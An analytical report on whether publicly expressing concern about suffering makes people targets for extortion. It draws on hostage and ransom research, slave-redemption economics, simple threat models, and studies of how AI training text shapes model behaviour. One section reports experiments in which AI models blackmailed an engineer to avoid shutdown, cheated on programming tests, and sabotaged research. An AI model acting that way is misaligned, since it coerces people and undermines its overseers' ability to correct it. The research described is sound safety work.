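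Extortion is not on this list, although elsewhere in the guide DiGiovanni describes AI systems that create suffering as a tactic in a conflict. The omission doesn't show that DiGiovanni considered the danger and dismissed it. Drawing on a 2020 book by Vinding, the guide advises advocates to encourage reflection that open-minded people would welcome even if they reached different conclusions. That could reduce hostility and discourage fanaticism, but a threatener could still learn who cares about suffering.

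These researchers still want more concern for suffering. DiGiovanni describes philosophical work on suffering-focused ethics as a priority of the Center for Reducing Suffering, another group in the field. In 2025, proposals for reducing s-risks still included persuading people to give more priority to preventing suffering, along with promoting cooperation, designing AI systems that avoid the worst conflicts, and keeping malevolent people from doing great harm.

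These writers recognise that being open about one's values can have drawbacks, but the drawbacks they describe mostly concern potential allies and ideological opponents. One concern in the 2025 proposals is that people will associate s-risks with one narrow moral view, or think that work on them takes resources away from other problems, and the proposals recommend emphasising goals that many people share. When Clifton's agenda first appeared, a reader similarly suggested that stating the moral goal openly might make the technical work simpler but could also put off people whose cooperation would be useful, such as an AI developer who eats meat and wants factory farming to spread into space.

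## What do hostage-taking and similar cases show?

Researchers on extreme suffering have mostly drawn on game theory and imagined AI systems when writing about threats. But people have used others' concern for victims as leverage for centuries, and the historical record gives some idea of whom they chose to pressure and what happened after someone paid.

### Hostages and shields

Bazargan's *Moral Coercion* (2014) compares two cases. In one, a villain will kill fifty innocent hostages unless you kill her enemy, who is also innocent. In the other, she sets out to kill the enemy herself. She knows you would shoot her to prevent it, so she grabs three children as a shield.

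In the hostage case, the villain makes a conditional threat. She will kill the hostages if you refuse and release them if you obey. In the shield case, she makes no threat or demand, but she has made it impossible for you to stop her without shooting through the children. Bazargan counts both as moral coercion because the villain makes sure that you can't prevent both harms, and relies on your conscience to make you choose the smaller one, which is the one she wants.

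The man with the hens is attempting something milder, which Bazargan calls partial moral coercion. Paying him $5,000 doesn't wrong a third party the way killing the villain's enemy would, although other animals may lose a good deal of help if the charity would have spent the money on them.

Armed groups also use real captives as shields. The terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, notes that hostages can protect their captors from bombing and other military action. According to the paper's foreword, the foreigners whom Shia extremists abducted in Lebanon in the 1980s protected the kidnappers from American retaliation. The tactic works only against an enemy who is reluctant to kill the captives, so here known concern for victims does help to put them in danger. But fighters who use human shields usually already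 have an enemy, so these cases tell us little about how someone free to choose whom to threaten would decide.

Bazargan describes the villain as "hacking" your aims. The villain makes it so that you would achieve your goals better if you didn't have them. If you cared nothing for the hostages, she would have had no reason to take them. But this is true only if she knows what you care about, which was the third premise above. If she takes the hostages without finding out, and you turn out not to care, fifty people die anyway.

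### When may the target refuse?

A person who refuses to give a robber her own money may be foolish, but she wrongs nobody. If other people will suffer because she refuses, refusing may be wrong. Moral coercion of this kind can leave her with no permissible alternative to complying. Bazargan nonetheless finds two reasons to refuse.

One argument depends on the common view that killing someone intentionally is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Suppose the villain throws a bomb from a roof towards thirty children. She expects you to grab it and throw it in the only direction you can, towards her enemy. You don't intend the enemy's death, but the villain does, and you would be carrying out her plan. Bazargan argues that you should therefore give the death as much weight as an intentional killing. This makes giving in harder to justify, but only when you would do the harm yourself.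 It doesn't apply in the shield case, where giving in means standing aside.

People also have a limited right not to serve as someone else's tool. When the two harms are nearly equal, this right can permit you to refuse even though refusing leads to the worse outcome. If the bomb had rolled off the roof by accident, you would not have this permission, because nobody would be using you.

The difference between fifty deaths and one is presumably too large for this to matter. But suppose the bomb would kill two children and throwing it away would kill one adult. On Bazargan's view, you might have to save the children if the bomb fell by accident, but be free to let them die if a villain threw it. The children are in equal danger either way, and it is hard to see why they should die for the sake of your independence. Bazargan also observes that the two situations may look identical to you, since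 a bomb falls from the sky in both. You might therefore not know whether you were allowed to refuse.

Bazargan's argument gives the charity little help. Paying the man with the hens kills nobody, so there is no intended killing to count more heavily. The charity could still claim a right not to serve as his tool, which would let it refuse if the hens' suffering was only slightly worse than the loss of the money. But the argument is least useful to people who care only about reducing suffering, whom moral coercion affects most, because they can't accept a right that protects them by leaving the hens to suffer.

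But someone with an absolute rule against killing innocent people won't kill the villain's enemy, however many hostages are at stake. Bazargan accepts that moral coercion has little effect on her. The man with the hens could still extort money from her, because her rule doesn't forbid paying him.

Bazargan doesn't try to cover everything that bears on the decision. For this report, the largest omission is how giving in affects later victims. Whether paying for one set of hostages leads to the capture of more is an empirical question that governments have argued about for half a century.

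### Do ransoms lead to more kidnappings?

The United States has had a no-concessions policy since March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. The group's demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers killed two Americans and a Belgian hours after they heard about the remark. According to Jenkins, Nixon's answer to a particular question then became a general rule.

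*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the best evidence that concessions are dangerous. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. Most of the ten are in the European Union, so the last two groups overlap. The paper uses a changepoint model, which looks for dates at which the underlying rate of kidnappings shifted. It estimates that concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group. For the longer period from 1978, the estimate is 26 to 57 per cent.

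These are large effects, but the groups differed less in practice than in policy. Jenkins reports that from 2001 to 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans and 23.8 per cent of those involving citizens of the ten paying countries. Before 2001 the American figure was 23.1 per cent, slightly higher than the 20.2 per cent for the paying countries. The earlier American figure may reflect concessions by other governments on behalf of American hostages, and the Reagan administration's secret sale of arms to Iran in the hope of freeing Americans in Lebanon.

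The effect of concessions is also difficult to separate from the effect of changes in the kidnappers themselves. A group that gains territory may take more hostages and bargain harder over them, so kidnappings and concessions could rise together even if neither caused the other. Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, give some reason to take this seriously. They followed 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and found that changes in territorial control, links to criminals and deadliness in combat all influenced how often a group kidnapped people.

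Simple counts of victims don't suggest that refusing to pay ransoms protects anyone. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. The think tank found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. These figures aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were working in dangerous places, so they can't show that the policy made no difference.

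Jenkins looked at a longer record and was similarly sceptical. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, an average of about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, although the policy stayed the same after 1973. With so few cases, even a fairly large deterrent effect would be easy to miss.

Ransom policy seems to matter more after hostages are taken than before. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of the Britons and 25 per cent of the Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, while all four Americans died. Jenkins warns that hatred of the United States explains part of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that kidnappers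 respond to what they think a government will pay, but often only when deciding what to do with a captive they already have.

### Unknown nationalities and hidden payments

One reason may be that kidnappers frequently don't know whom they are taking. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded in a 2015 West Point study, which Jenkins summarises, that many kidnappers seize people who happen to be within reach. In some countries criminal gangs take whoever they can and sell the captives to terrorists, who only then work out how to exploit them.

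Comparisons between countries can therefore miss an effect of paying ransoms. Suppose equal numbers of French and American aid workers use a road where kidnappers, who can't tell the two groups apart, seize 50 of each a year. France then starts paying ransoms, which makes kidnapping more profitable, and the kidnappers begin seizing 100 of each. A researcher who compared the two countries would find no difference between them, even though the French payments had doubled the risk to both groups. Loertscher and Milton found little sign that kidnappers targeted particular nationalities, but they allow that ransoms may encourage terrorist groups to expand their operations in general.

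The same thing could happen to people who care about suffering. If threateners can't tell which charities would pay, a charity that gives in may lead them to threaten others that would never pay.

Secrecy makes the data less reliable. Insight Threat Intel's *Paying Terrorist Ransoms* describes a review of 20 countries that found large differences between what they said about ransoms and what they did. The American policy binds only the government, and families and companies have often paid. When a database records a secret payment as a refusal, refusing looks less effective than it is. Some kidnappers believed that successful rescues were cover stories for ransom deals, so a government could refuse every demand and still have a reputation for paying. The data also can't include the kidnappings that a policy deterred.

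Many kidnappings aren't extortion. Liu and Eisner note that a vast number involve no demand and that most happen locally, to local residents. Insurgents also kidnap people to enforce taxes or control a population. Even when kidnappers receive money, it may not have been their original purpose. The opinion piece *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that terrorists usually begin with political demands and turn to ransom later, and says that ISIS held its 17 hostages in Syria for many months before asking for money.

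Newer research hasn't settled whether paying ransoms makes someone a more attractive target. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 article by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who found that ransom payments in West Africa led to more terrorism in some cases. That may be because ransoms pay for weapons, which is a good reason not to pay but is little evidence about whether kidnappers prefer targets who pay.

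### Buying people out of slavery

In the 1990s, during Sudan's civil war, Western charities bought slaves from traders to free them. Their critics feared that the extra demand would lead traders to capture more people. The philosopher Martin Bunzl shared this fear. *Buying Freedom* (Appiah and Bunzl 2007) collects essays on the subject, including one by the economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger.

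Karlan and Krueger's analysis was more encouraging. According to Bunzl's summary in *Fusion*, they concluded that buying the freedom of ten slaves leads to the enslavement of at most ten other people, and probably fewer. In *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, Cowen and Tabarrok show why with a textbook example. At first, owners buy 1,000 slaves at $15 each. When charities enter the market, the price rises to $30. At that price, owners want only 600 slaves, but traders supply 2,200. The charities buy and free the other 1,600. Of these, 1,200 would never have been enslaved without the extra demand, so 400 fewer people end up in slavery.

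In this model, the charities can't increase the number of people in slavery, because their buying never lowers the price and so never makes owners want more slaves. How much good the charities do depends on how strongly traders respond. If the number of slaves is fixed, every person freed means one fewer in captivity, as Cowen and Tabarrok also show. If traders can supply any number at $15, the price stays at $15 and traders replace everyone the charities free.

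However, counting only those who remain enslaved leaves out the suffering of the people captured for sale to the charities. In the textbook example, the number of captures rises from 1,000 to 2,200. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent the terror of a raid might reasonably think the programme had made things worse. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) drops the assumption that buyers and sellers find each other immediately, and in its model too redemption can increase captures. That is plausible, since a raider who expects a quick sale has more reason to go raiding. These theoretical results show how compassion could increase the supply of victims, but they don't measure how many additional people Sudanese raiders took.

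A trader who would otherwise have sold a captive to a slave owner is merely selling to a different buyer when he sells to a charity. But the additional 1,200 captives are more like the hens on the farm that someone opened because he expected charities to pay for closures. Their captors cause suffering so that they can charge to relieve it, which comes close to extortion even though nobody needs to threaten the charities or state a demand.

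Compassion can also attract fraud. Critics alleged that some of the "slaves" in Sudan were free people who shared the proceeds with the seller. When churches tried to free hostages in Lebanon in the 1980s, con men who made no threats and had no hostages to release claimed to be in contact with the kidnappers. The foreword to Jenkins's paper says that two of them got a down payment from the Church of England.

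### Save Toby

The closest case to the man with the hens was probably a joke. In early 2005 the owner of a pet rabbit posted pictures of it on a website called Save Toby and said he would eat the rabbit on 30 June unless people gave $50,000. Marginal Revolution's *Markets in bunny lives?* (2005) quotes him as writing, "I don't want to eat Toby, he is my friend". The owner accepted donations and sold merchandise.

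In *SaveToby.com*, the law professor Eric Goldman wondered why anyone was upset, since people eat rabbits every day. He saw the site as an application of the Coase theorem, the economic idea that people affected by a harm can pay the person responsible to stop. The site would be offering a trade if its owner had been planning to eat rabbit. But the owner said he didn't want to eat Toby, so if he was sincere, this was extortion.

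Snopes, a website that investigates rumours, concluded that the site's owner wasn't serious. The balance shown on the site, $16,380.18 on 1 March, didn't track donations. The owner changed it from time to time to make it look as though money was coming in. Some people may well have sent money, but nobody knows how much, and PayPal eventually shut down the donation account. Two similar sites asked for a million euros to spare a rabbit called Bernd and a million dollars to spare one called Fluffy. They appear to have been jokes as well, so they show that the idea was easy to copy but not that it was profitable.

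The owner of Save Toby also didn't need to find out who cared about rabbits, because he could put up a website that reached everyone at almost no cost and let the people who cared find him. A list of people who had publicly expressed concern would have helped him little.

### Why these targets?

Almost everyone a kidnapper might write to wants the hostage back, so the ransom studies can't compare targets who care with targets who don't. They compare governments that pay with governments that refuse, and both kinds care about their citizens. The choice of victim also largely determines the target. If gunmen seize a French engineer, they can write to his family, his employer or the French government. The man with the hens can buy any hens and then look for whoever is most likely to pay, so people's concerns could affect his choice of target more than a kidnapper's.

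Wealth mattered in Argentina in the early 1970s. The government refused to concede, so the guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping business executives, whose companies were willing to pay. Jenkins says that demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A guerrilla group in neighbouring Uruguay needed about thirty bank robberies to raise $1 million, which its Argentine counterparts could get from a single kidnapping. The Argentine guerrillas had no reason to think that the companies were unusually compassionate.

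But kidnappers don't always look for the rich. Governments used to pay ransoms for foreigners taken in the Sahel while denying it. The African Mirror's *Kidnapping crisis in West Africa shifts from foreign to local targets* reports that extremists there now take mostly local people. The kidnappers typically release them in return for a ransom or for motorcycles, phones, livestock or food. Each victim brings in little, but a great many are within reach.

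A record of giving in seems to attract further demands, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. In September 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the kidnapped American ambassador. Guerrillas abducted the Japanese consul general the following February, and the government complied again. It gave up 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June and eventually 70 for the Swiss ambassador, kidnapped that December. But kidnappings continued in Uruguay too, where the government refused the kidnappers' demands, and by the mid-1970s they had declined in both countries and in Argentina. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible.

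A threatener also learns more from a payment than from a statement of concern. The United States obviously cares about American hostages but still refuses to pay for them. Anyone who knows only that a charity cares about hens has to guess whether the charity would act like Brazil or the United States.

Some religious orders did combine public concern with a record of paying. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, Muslim pirates raided the coasts of southern Europe for Christian captives, and Spanish friars of the Trinitarian and Mercedarian orders specialised in negotiating and delivering ransoms. Churches in American ports also collected "redemption money" for captured sailors. The friars were very open about their concern for captives, and the pirates had good reason to expect them to pay. But the pirates also used captives as slaves and could get ransoms from families, so they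 might have taken just as many people without the friars.

The cases support the claim that concern for victims can attract threats, especially when the person who cares has money or has paid before. They provide almost no evidence that announcing the concern makes things worse, because none compares people who spoke about it with equally concerned people who kept quiet.

Jenkins's evidence suggests that the likelihood of kidnappers going to prison protects victims best. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Animals have much less of this protection. When activists asked the company that hosted Save Toby to take the site down, it replied that eating a rabbit was perfectly legal.

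## Does speaking publicly about suffering add to the danger?

Suppose two women care enough about hens to pay the man his $5,000. One publishes essays about animal suffering under her own name. The other gives to the same charities but has never told anyone. His letter would put the same pressure on both, because the pressure comes from what they care about. But he may be more likely to send it to the essayist.

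None of the historical cases compares two such people, so we can only ask how the essays could make a difference. There seem to be four ways. The essays could show a threatener how much their author cares, or give him the idea of threatening to cause suffering. They could give the author a reputation for giving in, or for refusing. They could also end up in the text that developers use to train AI systems, and make those systems more likely to threaten people.

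### What a threatener learns about the speaker

With the demand of 100 and the costs used earlier, the threatener expects to make 110p − 15 from each threat, where p is his estimate of the chance that the target gives in. Suppose he knows nothing about the essayist and puts p at 0.05. He expects to lose 9.5, so he leaves her alone. Then he reads her essays, raises p to 0.30 and expects to gain 18, so her essays lead him to threaten her. If 0.30 is accurate, seven in ten targets like her refuse, and he carries out the threat against half of those who refuse. Each threat then causes 350 units of suffering on average.

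Now suppose he already put p at 0.6, perhaps because she runs a sanctuary for hens. He would write to her even if she had never published anything, but her essays can still change how much he asks for. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would pay 100 and a 20 per cent chance that she would pay 250. He expects to gain 51 from the smaller demand and 37 from the larger one, so he asks for 100. If her essays persuade him that the chance of her paying 250 is 50 per cent, he expects to gain 115 from the larger demand, which is more than the 95 he would gain if she were certain to pay 100. The victims also do worse, because the chance that she refuses rises from 40 to 50 per cent, which raises the average suffering from 200 units to 250.

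Speech matters most, then, when a threatener would otherwise think concern too rare to be worth looking for. Suppose ten people in a hundred would pay if threatened. Writing to people at random loses the threatener 4 per letter on average, so he sends none. If five of the ten publish essays about suffering, he can write to those five and make 95 from each. The other five are as safe as before, because concern is even rarer among those who haven't published.

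The result reverses if twenty of the hundred would pay. He then makes 7 per letter by writing to everybody, whether or not anyone has spoken. Eighty people refuse, and he carries out the threat forty times. If all twenty concerned people speak up, he writes only to them, they pay, and no hens starve. The speakers are no worse off if his demand stays at 100, because they would have got his letter and paid anyway. The hens are better off, at least until other people notice how much money he is making. This also assumes that the essays reliably show who will pay. If half of the essayists refuse, some hens starve.

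An essay may also change who receives a threat without increasing the number of threats. If the man has time for only one letter, he will send it to the essayist instead of the quiet donor. The essayist then has reason to regret her essays, but the hens are in the same danger either way. Someone deciding what is safe for herself may therefore reach a different answer from someone who wants to protect the victims.

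What she writes also affects p. An essay saying that no price is too high to prevent torture raises it. An essay explaining that she judges every dollar by the suffering it could prevent may lower it, because it suggests that she would refuse unless the threatened harm was large compared with what the money could do elsewhere. Both essays show openly that she cares about suffering, but a threatener who read them carefully would respond to them differently.

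Essays are also fairly weak evidence of concern, since it is easy to write that you care. Ten years of large donations or a job at an animal charity would reveal more. Charities can't hide what they are for without losing their donors. A person who stops writing removes only one of several clues, and can't withdraw what she has already published. A threatener who could read bank records and private messages would hardly need the essays. Essays probably matter most to a threatener who can make a believable threat but has to rely on what people say about themselves.

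### Does discussing threats give anyone the idea?

Some people avoid discussing threats of extreme suffering because they think a future AI system might learn the tactic from the discussion. They see the subject as a possible information hazard, meaning information that could do harm by spreading. Kat Woods (2025) argues against this caution in *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Woods posted the piece on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The forum's *S-risk* page dates it to 11 December 2025.

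Woods thinks that a superintelligent AI would need no help in thinking of threats, and compares the worry to a snail's fear of giving humans ideas about slime. Such a system would also have read the whole internet, so keeping quiet now would make almost no difference to what it knew. Besides, the idea is very old. People have threatened others with eternal torment for thousands of years, and drug cartels and authoritarian governments threaten to torture people's families. (Woods also argues that ordinary threats would be cheaper and more effective than threats against simulated minds, which a later section takes up.)

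This is a convincing answer to the worry about giving an AI ideas. Bostrom suggested in print in 2014 that an AI might mistreat simulated minds as blackmail, and anything that could run such simulations could surely have thought of it unaided. Human threateners are less inventive, and the imitations of Save Toby suggest that some copy what they see. But those imitators copied a working example of the tactic, not an academic discussion of it.

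However, the fact that torture is an old idea doesn't settle whether the essays add to the danger, because knowing how to make a threat is different from knowing who would give in to it. A kidnapper who knows about ransom notes still has to find a family that can pay. Woods's premise that the AI will have read everything is a reason for concern here, because it would have read the essays and could learn people's values from them. If it could work out those values from other evidence, the essays would again add little, but that depends on how much other evidence there is about a particular person.

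Woods's remaining argument is that openness helps research, because a small closed circle is unlikely to solve a complex problem. Woods thinks progress on s-risks has not been large or clear. More people with good values would bring more approaches, which matters when nobody knows which approach is right. This could justify open discussion even if it carried some risk. But the argument supports publishing research on how to prevent threats more than it supports announcing how much one would personally give up to stop them, because outside researchers can understand the problem without knowing that.

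A commenter replied that these arguments have merit but aren't new, and that there are plausible arguments on the other side. The commenter was unsure whether more open discussion would do good or harm overall, and recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution, with perhaps a little more in some respects and a little less in others.

The commenter objected more strongly to how Woods had gone about it. The commenter thought that someone who doubts a subject is dangerous should first discuss it privately with people who are more worried, find out how widely opinions vary, and consider whether she is falling victim to the unilateralist's curse. This is the tendency for a group to do something risky because any one member can do it alone, which leaves the decision to the most optimistic member. If ten people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful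 article is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65 per cent. Publishing is also much harder to undo than waiting. The commenter suggested taking the post down unless Woods had already had such conversations.

Woods answered that she had talked privately with a number of people and heard no argument that changed her mind, and she invited more. But the commenter had pointed out a difficulty with such public invitations. People usually can't explain why a subject is dangerous without discussing the dangerous part, so those who are most worried tend to stay out of the debate. Published opinion will then lean towards openness whether or not openness is safe. This is a reason to give little weight to the shortage of published counterarguments, though the same reasoning could keep a mistaken worry from ever being checked. Private discussion would help only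 if worried people were willing to take part.

### Reputations for paying and for refusing

The threatener's estimate of p depends on how he thinks the essayist behaves under pressure as well as on how much she cares. She could try to lower it by announcing that she never pays, but the more obvious her concern is, the more convincing the announcement has to be. Suppose her essays have raised p to 0.30. His threat stops being profitable below about 0.14, so the announcement deters him only if he thinks there is at least a 55 per cent chance that she will keep her word. If his estimate started at 0.60, he would have to be about 77 per cent sure.

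A promise not to give in to threats may not be convincing enough on its own. Governments have promised not to pay ransoms and then paid them in secret, and a threatener who knows this will doubt other people's promises too. He will probably learn more from how his target responds to the first threat. A charity that publicly celebrates paying to rescue animals may give him the information he wants even if it has never published anything about ethics, particularly if he can't tell whether the payment was a bargain or a ransom.

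Someone who stays silent still has a reputation. If the threatener knows only that she belongs to a group of people who care about suffering, he will judge her by what he has heard about the others. Suppose two in ten members have paid. He may put p at 0.2 for all of them and expect to make 7 from each letter. A member who would never pay then has a reason to speak, because if she stays silent he can't tell her apart from the two who paid.

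Writing at length about the danger of extortion could help or harm a group's reputation. It might show that the members have thought about threats and prepared for them, or it might suggest that they expect to find it hard to refuse, which a threatener would like to know. Nobody seems to have measured which impression is stronger.

### The text that AI systems learn from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly from the internet (pretraining), and then train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). The internet text includes stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive or attack people. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this text to expect such behaviour of an AI, and then behave that way themselves. If so, writing about AI systems that threaten people could make such threats more likely, even though the idea of making them is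 obvious.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this suspicion by training small language models from scratch and varying only the material about AI in their training text. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, including news articles and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving, while the other's showed them behaving well when a lot was at stake.

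Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. They held back the rest to test whether the effect spread to other situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training.

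| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its choices here. But the extra stories of misbehaviour had only a small effect, and none on the held-back questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, even though many of them described an AI considering the bad action before rejecting it. This suggests that a text can discuss bad behaviour without encouraging it. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter took out neutral and favourable material too, so the result doesn't show that the frightening stories caused the problem.

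After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one that had read good examples. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct. But adding such documents near the end of pretraining could lastingly increase bad choices.

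These models were tiny by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and they only chose between two written answers rather than taking actions. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so some smaller differences may be chance. Their post-training was also much simpler than leading companies'. OpenAI published a follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in March 2026. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the good documents improved behaviour on tests that resembled the documents, but that the improvement disappeared in more realistic settings or after further training in reasoning.

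Models that learn to cheat on programming tests sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being a bad AI. Jose and Stastny tried to break this association by training a larger model on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

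The documents worked better when they introduced a link the model didn't already have. After about 19,000 documents saying that AI systems that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to reason that way about ethics. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents like these can create new associations more easily than override old ones. If the same is true of threats, more writing about torture as a tactic would change little, since that association is already widespread. A link between particular people and a readiness to pay would be newer, so a model might pick it up more easily. This is speculation, because neither experiment included a model choosing whom to threaten.

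A third set of experiments did involve blackmail. In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models, and those of other companies, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not prepared it for scenarios in which it could act on its own. They concluded that it therefore fell back on expectations about AI from its pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more when the AI was given a different name.

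Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming the behaviour on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments support this only indirectly, because good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories hadn't caused it. Training Claude to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas also reduced blackmail.

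In all these experiments, the relevant text was about how AI systems behave. An essay on why animal suffering matters usually doesn't mention AI, so there is little reason to expect that training on it would make a model more likely to make threats. Research on how an AI might use suffering as leverage is closer to the documents that Tice and colleagues added. But they added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of 40,000 long books. Kutasov and colleagues saw an effect from only 14 million tokens of stories, but they trained on the stories in a separate stage instead of mixing them with other internet text.

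### Should safety depend on silence?

*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that people should keep quiet because AI systems might read what they say. It argues that a plan that depends on silence is a bad one, because someone will always say what a developer would prefer left unsaid. An AI clever enough to be dangerous could also work out for itself that resources are useful. Silence would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the danger and would leave people less able to respond to it.

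The site accepts that public comment can affect a model, and gives xAI's chatbot Grok as an example. It says that one version called itself MechaHitler, and that the next version read people's posts about this and concluded that it was MechaHitler too. The site blames the engineers, not the people who posted. That seems fair, but the posts could have had an effect even if the engineers were to blame. Anyone deciding whether to publish has to allow for the fact that some developers are careless.

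The experiments nonetheless give the site some support. The model trained on almost no text about AI is the closest we have to a test of universal silence, and it still chose badly on 31 per cent of the questions the documents covered. Adding good examples to ordinary text reduced this to 9 per cent, and a developer can do that without anyone else's cooperation. Protecting people whose concern is already public is harder. A developer can train its own system not to make threats, but that won't stop a human extortioner or a less careful company's AI from looking up who has written about suffering.

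## Does winning more people to the concern raise or lower the danger?

Suppose the charity's campaigns raise the number of people in town who care about hens from one to ten. The man then has more people to write to, but there are also more people who might take him to court.

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how spreading a value could both raise and lower the danger. Spreading a value makes extortioners more likely to threaten that value instead of someone else's. But the people who share it may be able to retaliate, which makes threats against it riskier for the extortioner. The extortioner may also come to share the value, and then carrying out the threat would hurt him too. Baumann thinks this protection may be a weak argument for moral advocacy, but says it isn't clear whether it outweighs the added danger.

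A change of target can matter even if the number of threats stays the same. If the man would otherwise have threatened to burn down an empty warehouse, people who care about suffering have reason to regret that he threatened the hens instead.

The man would have much less reason to make the threat if he shared the concern about suffering. In the earlier model, starving the hens costs him 20. If he gave their suffering a weight of only 0.05, it would cost him another 50. A demand of 100 would then be worth making only if he had about a 30 per cent chance of getting the money, up from 14 per cent. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests reducing differences in values because a threat is more likely to harm the extortioner when most people share many values. But people willing to starve hens for money are probably among the last whom a campaign would persuade. Even if it won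 over nine tenths of the town, the man could easily be in the remaining tenth.

### One person who cares, then ten

Suppose each person who cares about the hens can spare 100. She would rather pay it than risk the hens starving, because at w = 0.5 and q = 0.5 preventing the threat is worth 250 to her. Making the threat costs the man 5. Each person can also cost him 30 afterwards, perhaps by suing him or warning his customers, and she does this whether or not anyone has paid.

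With one such person in town, he collects 100, loses 35 and keeps 65.

Now suppose ten people share the concern and act together in everything. They have a joint fund, so the extortionist can demand 1,000 for the same thousand hens. All ten retaliate, which costs him 300, and he keeps 695. That is more than ten times what he made before. Acting together has not protected them, because they pool their money as well as their power to retaliate.

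The result is very different if he can get at only one person's money, perhaps because the ten keep separate accounts and have agreed not to contribute to each other's ransoms. He then collects 100 from one of them, all ten retaliate, and he loses 205. But if they don't tell each other about his letters, he can write to each of them separately and use the same hens every time.

| Who pays and who retaliates | He collects | Retaliation costs him | He keeps |
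|---|---|---|---|
| One person, with no allies | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Ten pay from a joint fund and all retaliate | 1,000 | 300 | 695 |
| One of the ten pays and all retaliate | 100 | 300 | −205 |
| Ten pay separately and each retaliates only for herself | 1,000 | 300 | 650 |

Baumann reaches a similar conclusion by changing the example of Alice's button so that the button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of Bob's $10,000. If the ten coordinate perfectly, Alice has less to gain from threatening any one of them and just as much to fear. If they don't, she can threaten them separately with impunity, which Baumann suggests may be how ransomware works. He wonders whether a target could protect itself by splitting into many parts, although he isn't confident this would work and thinks joining up might be better. His example keeps the total amount of money fixed, whereas advocacy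 adds people who have money of their own, so it can increase what an extortioner stands to collect.

Hens also differ from Bob's savings in that starving them hurts all ten people who care about them, even if the man sends his letter to only one. The other nine therefore have their own reason to retaliate if they find out.

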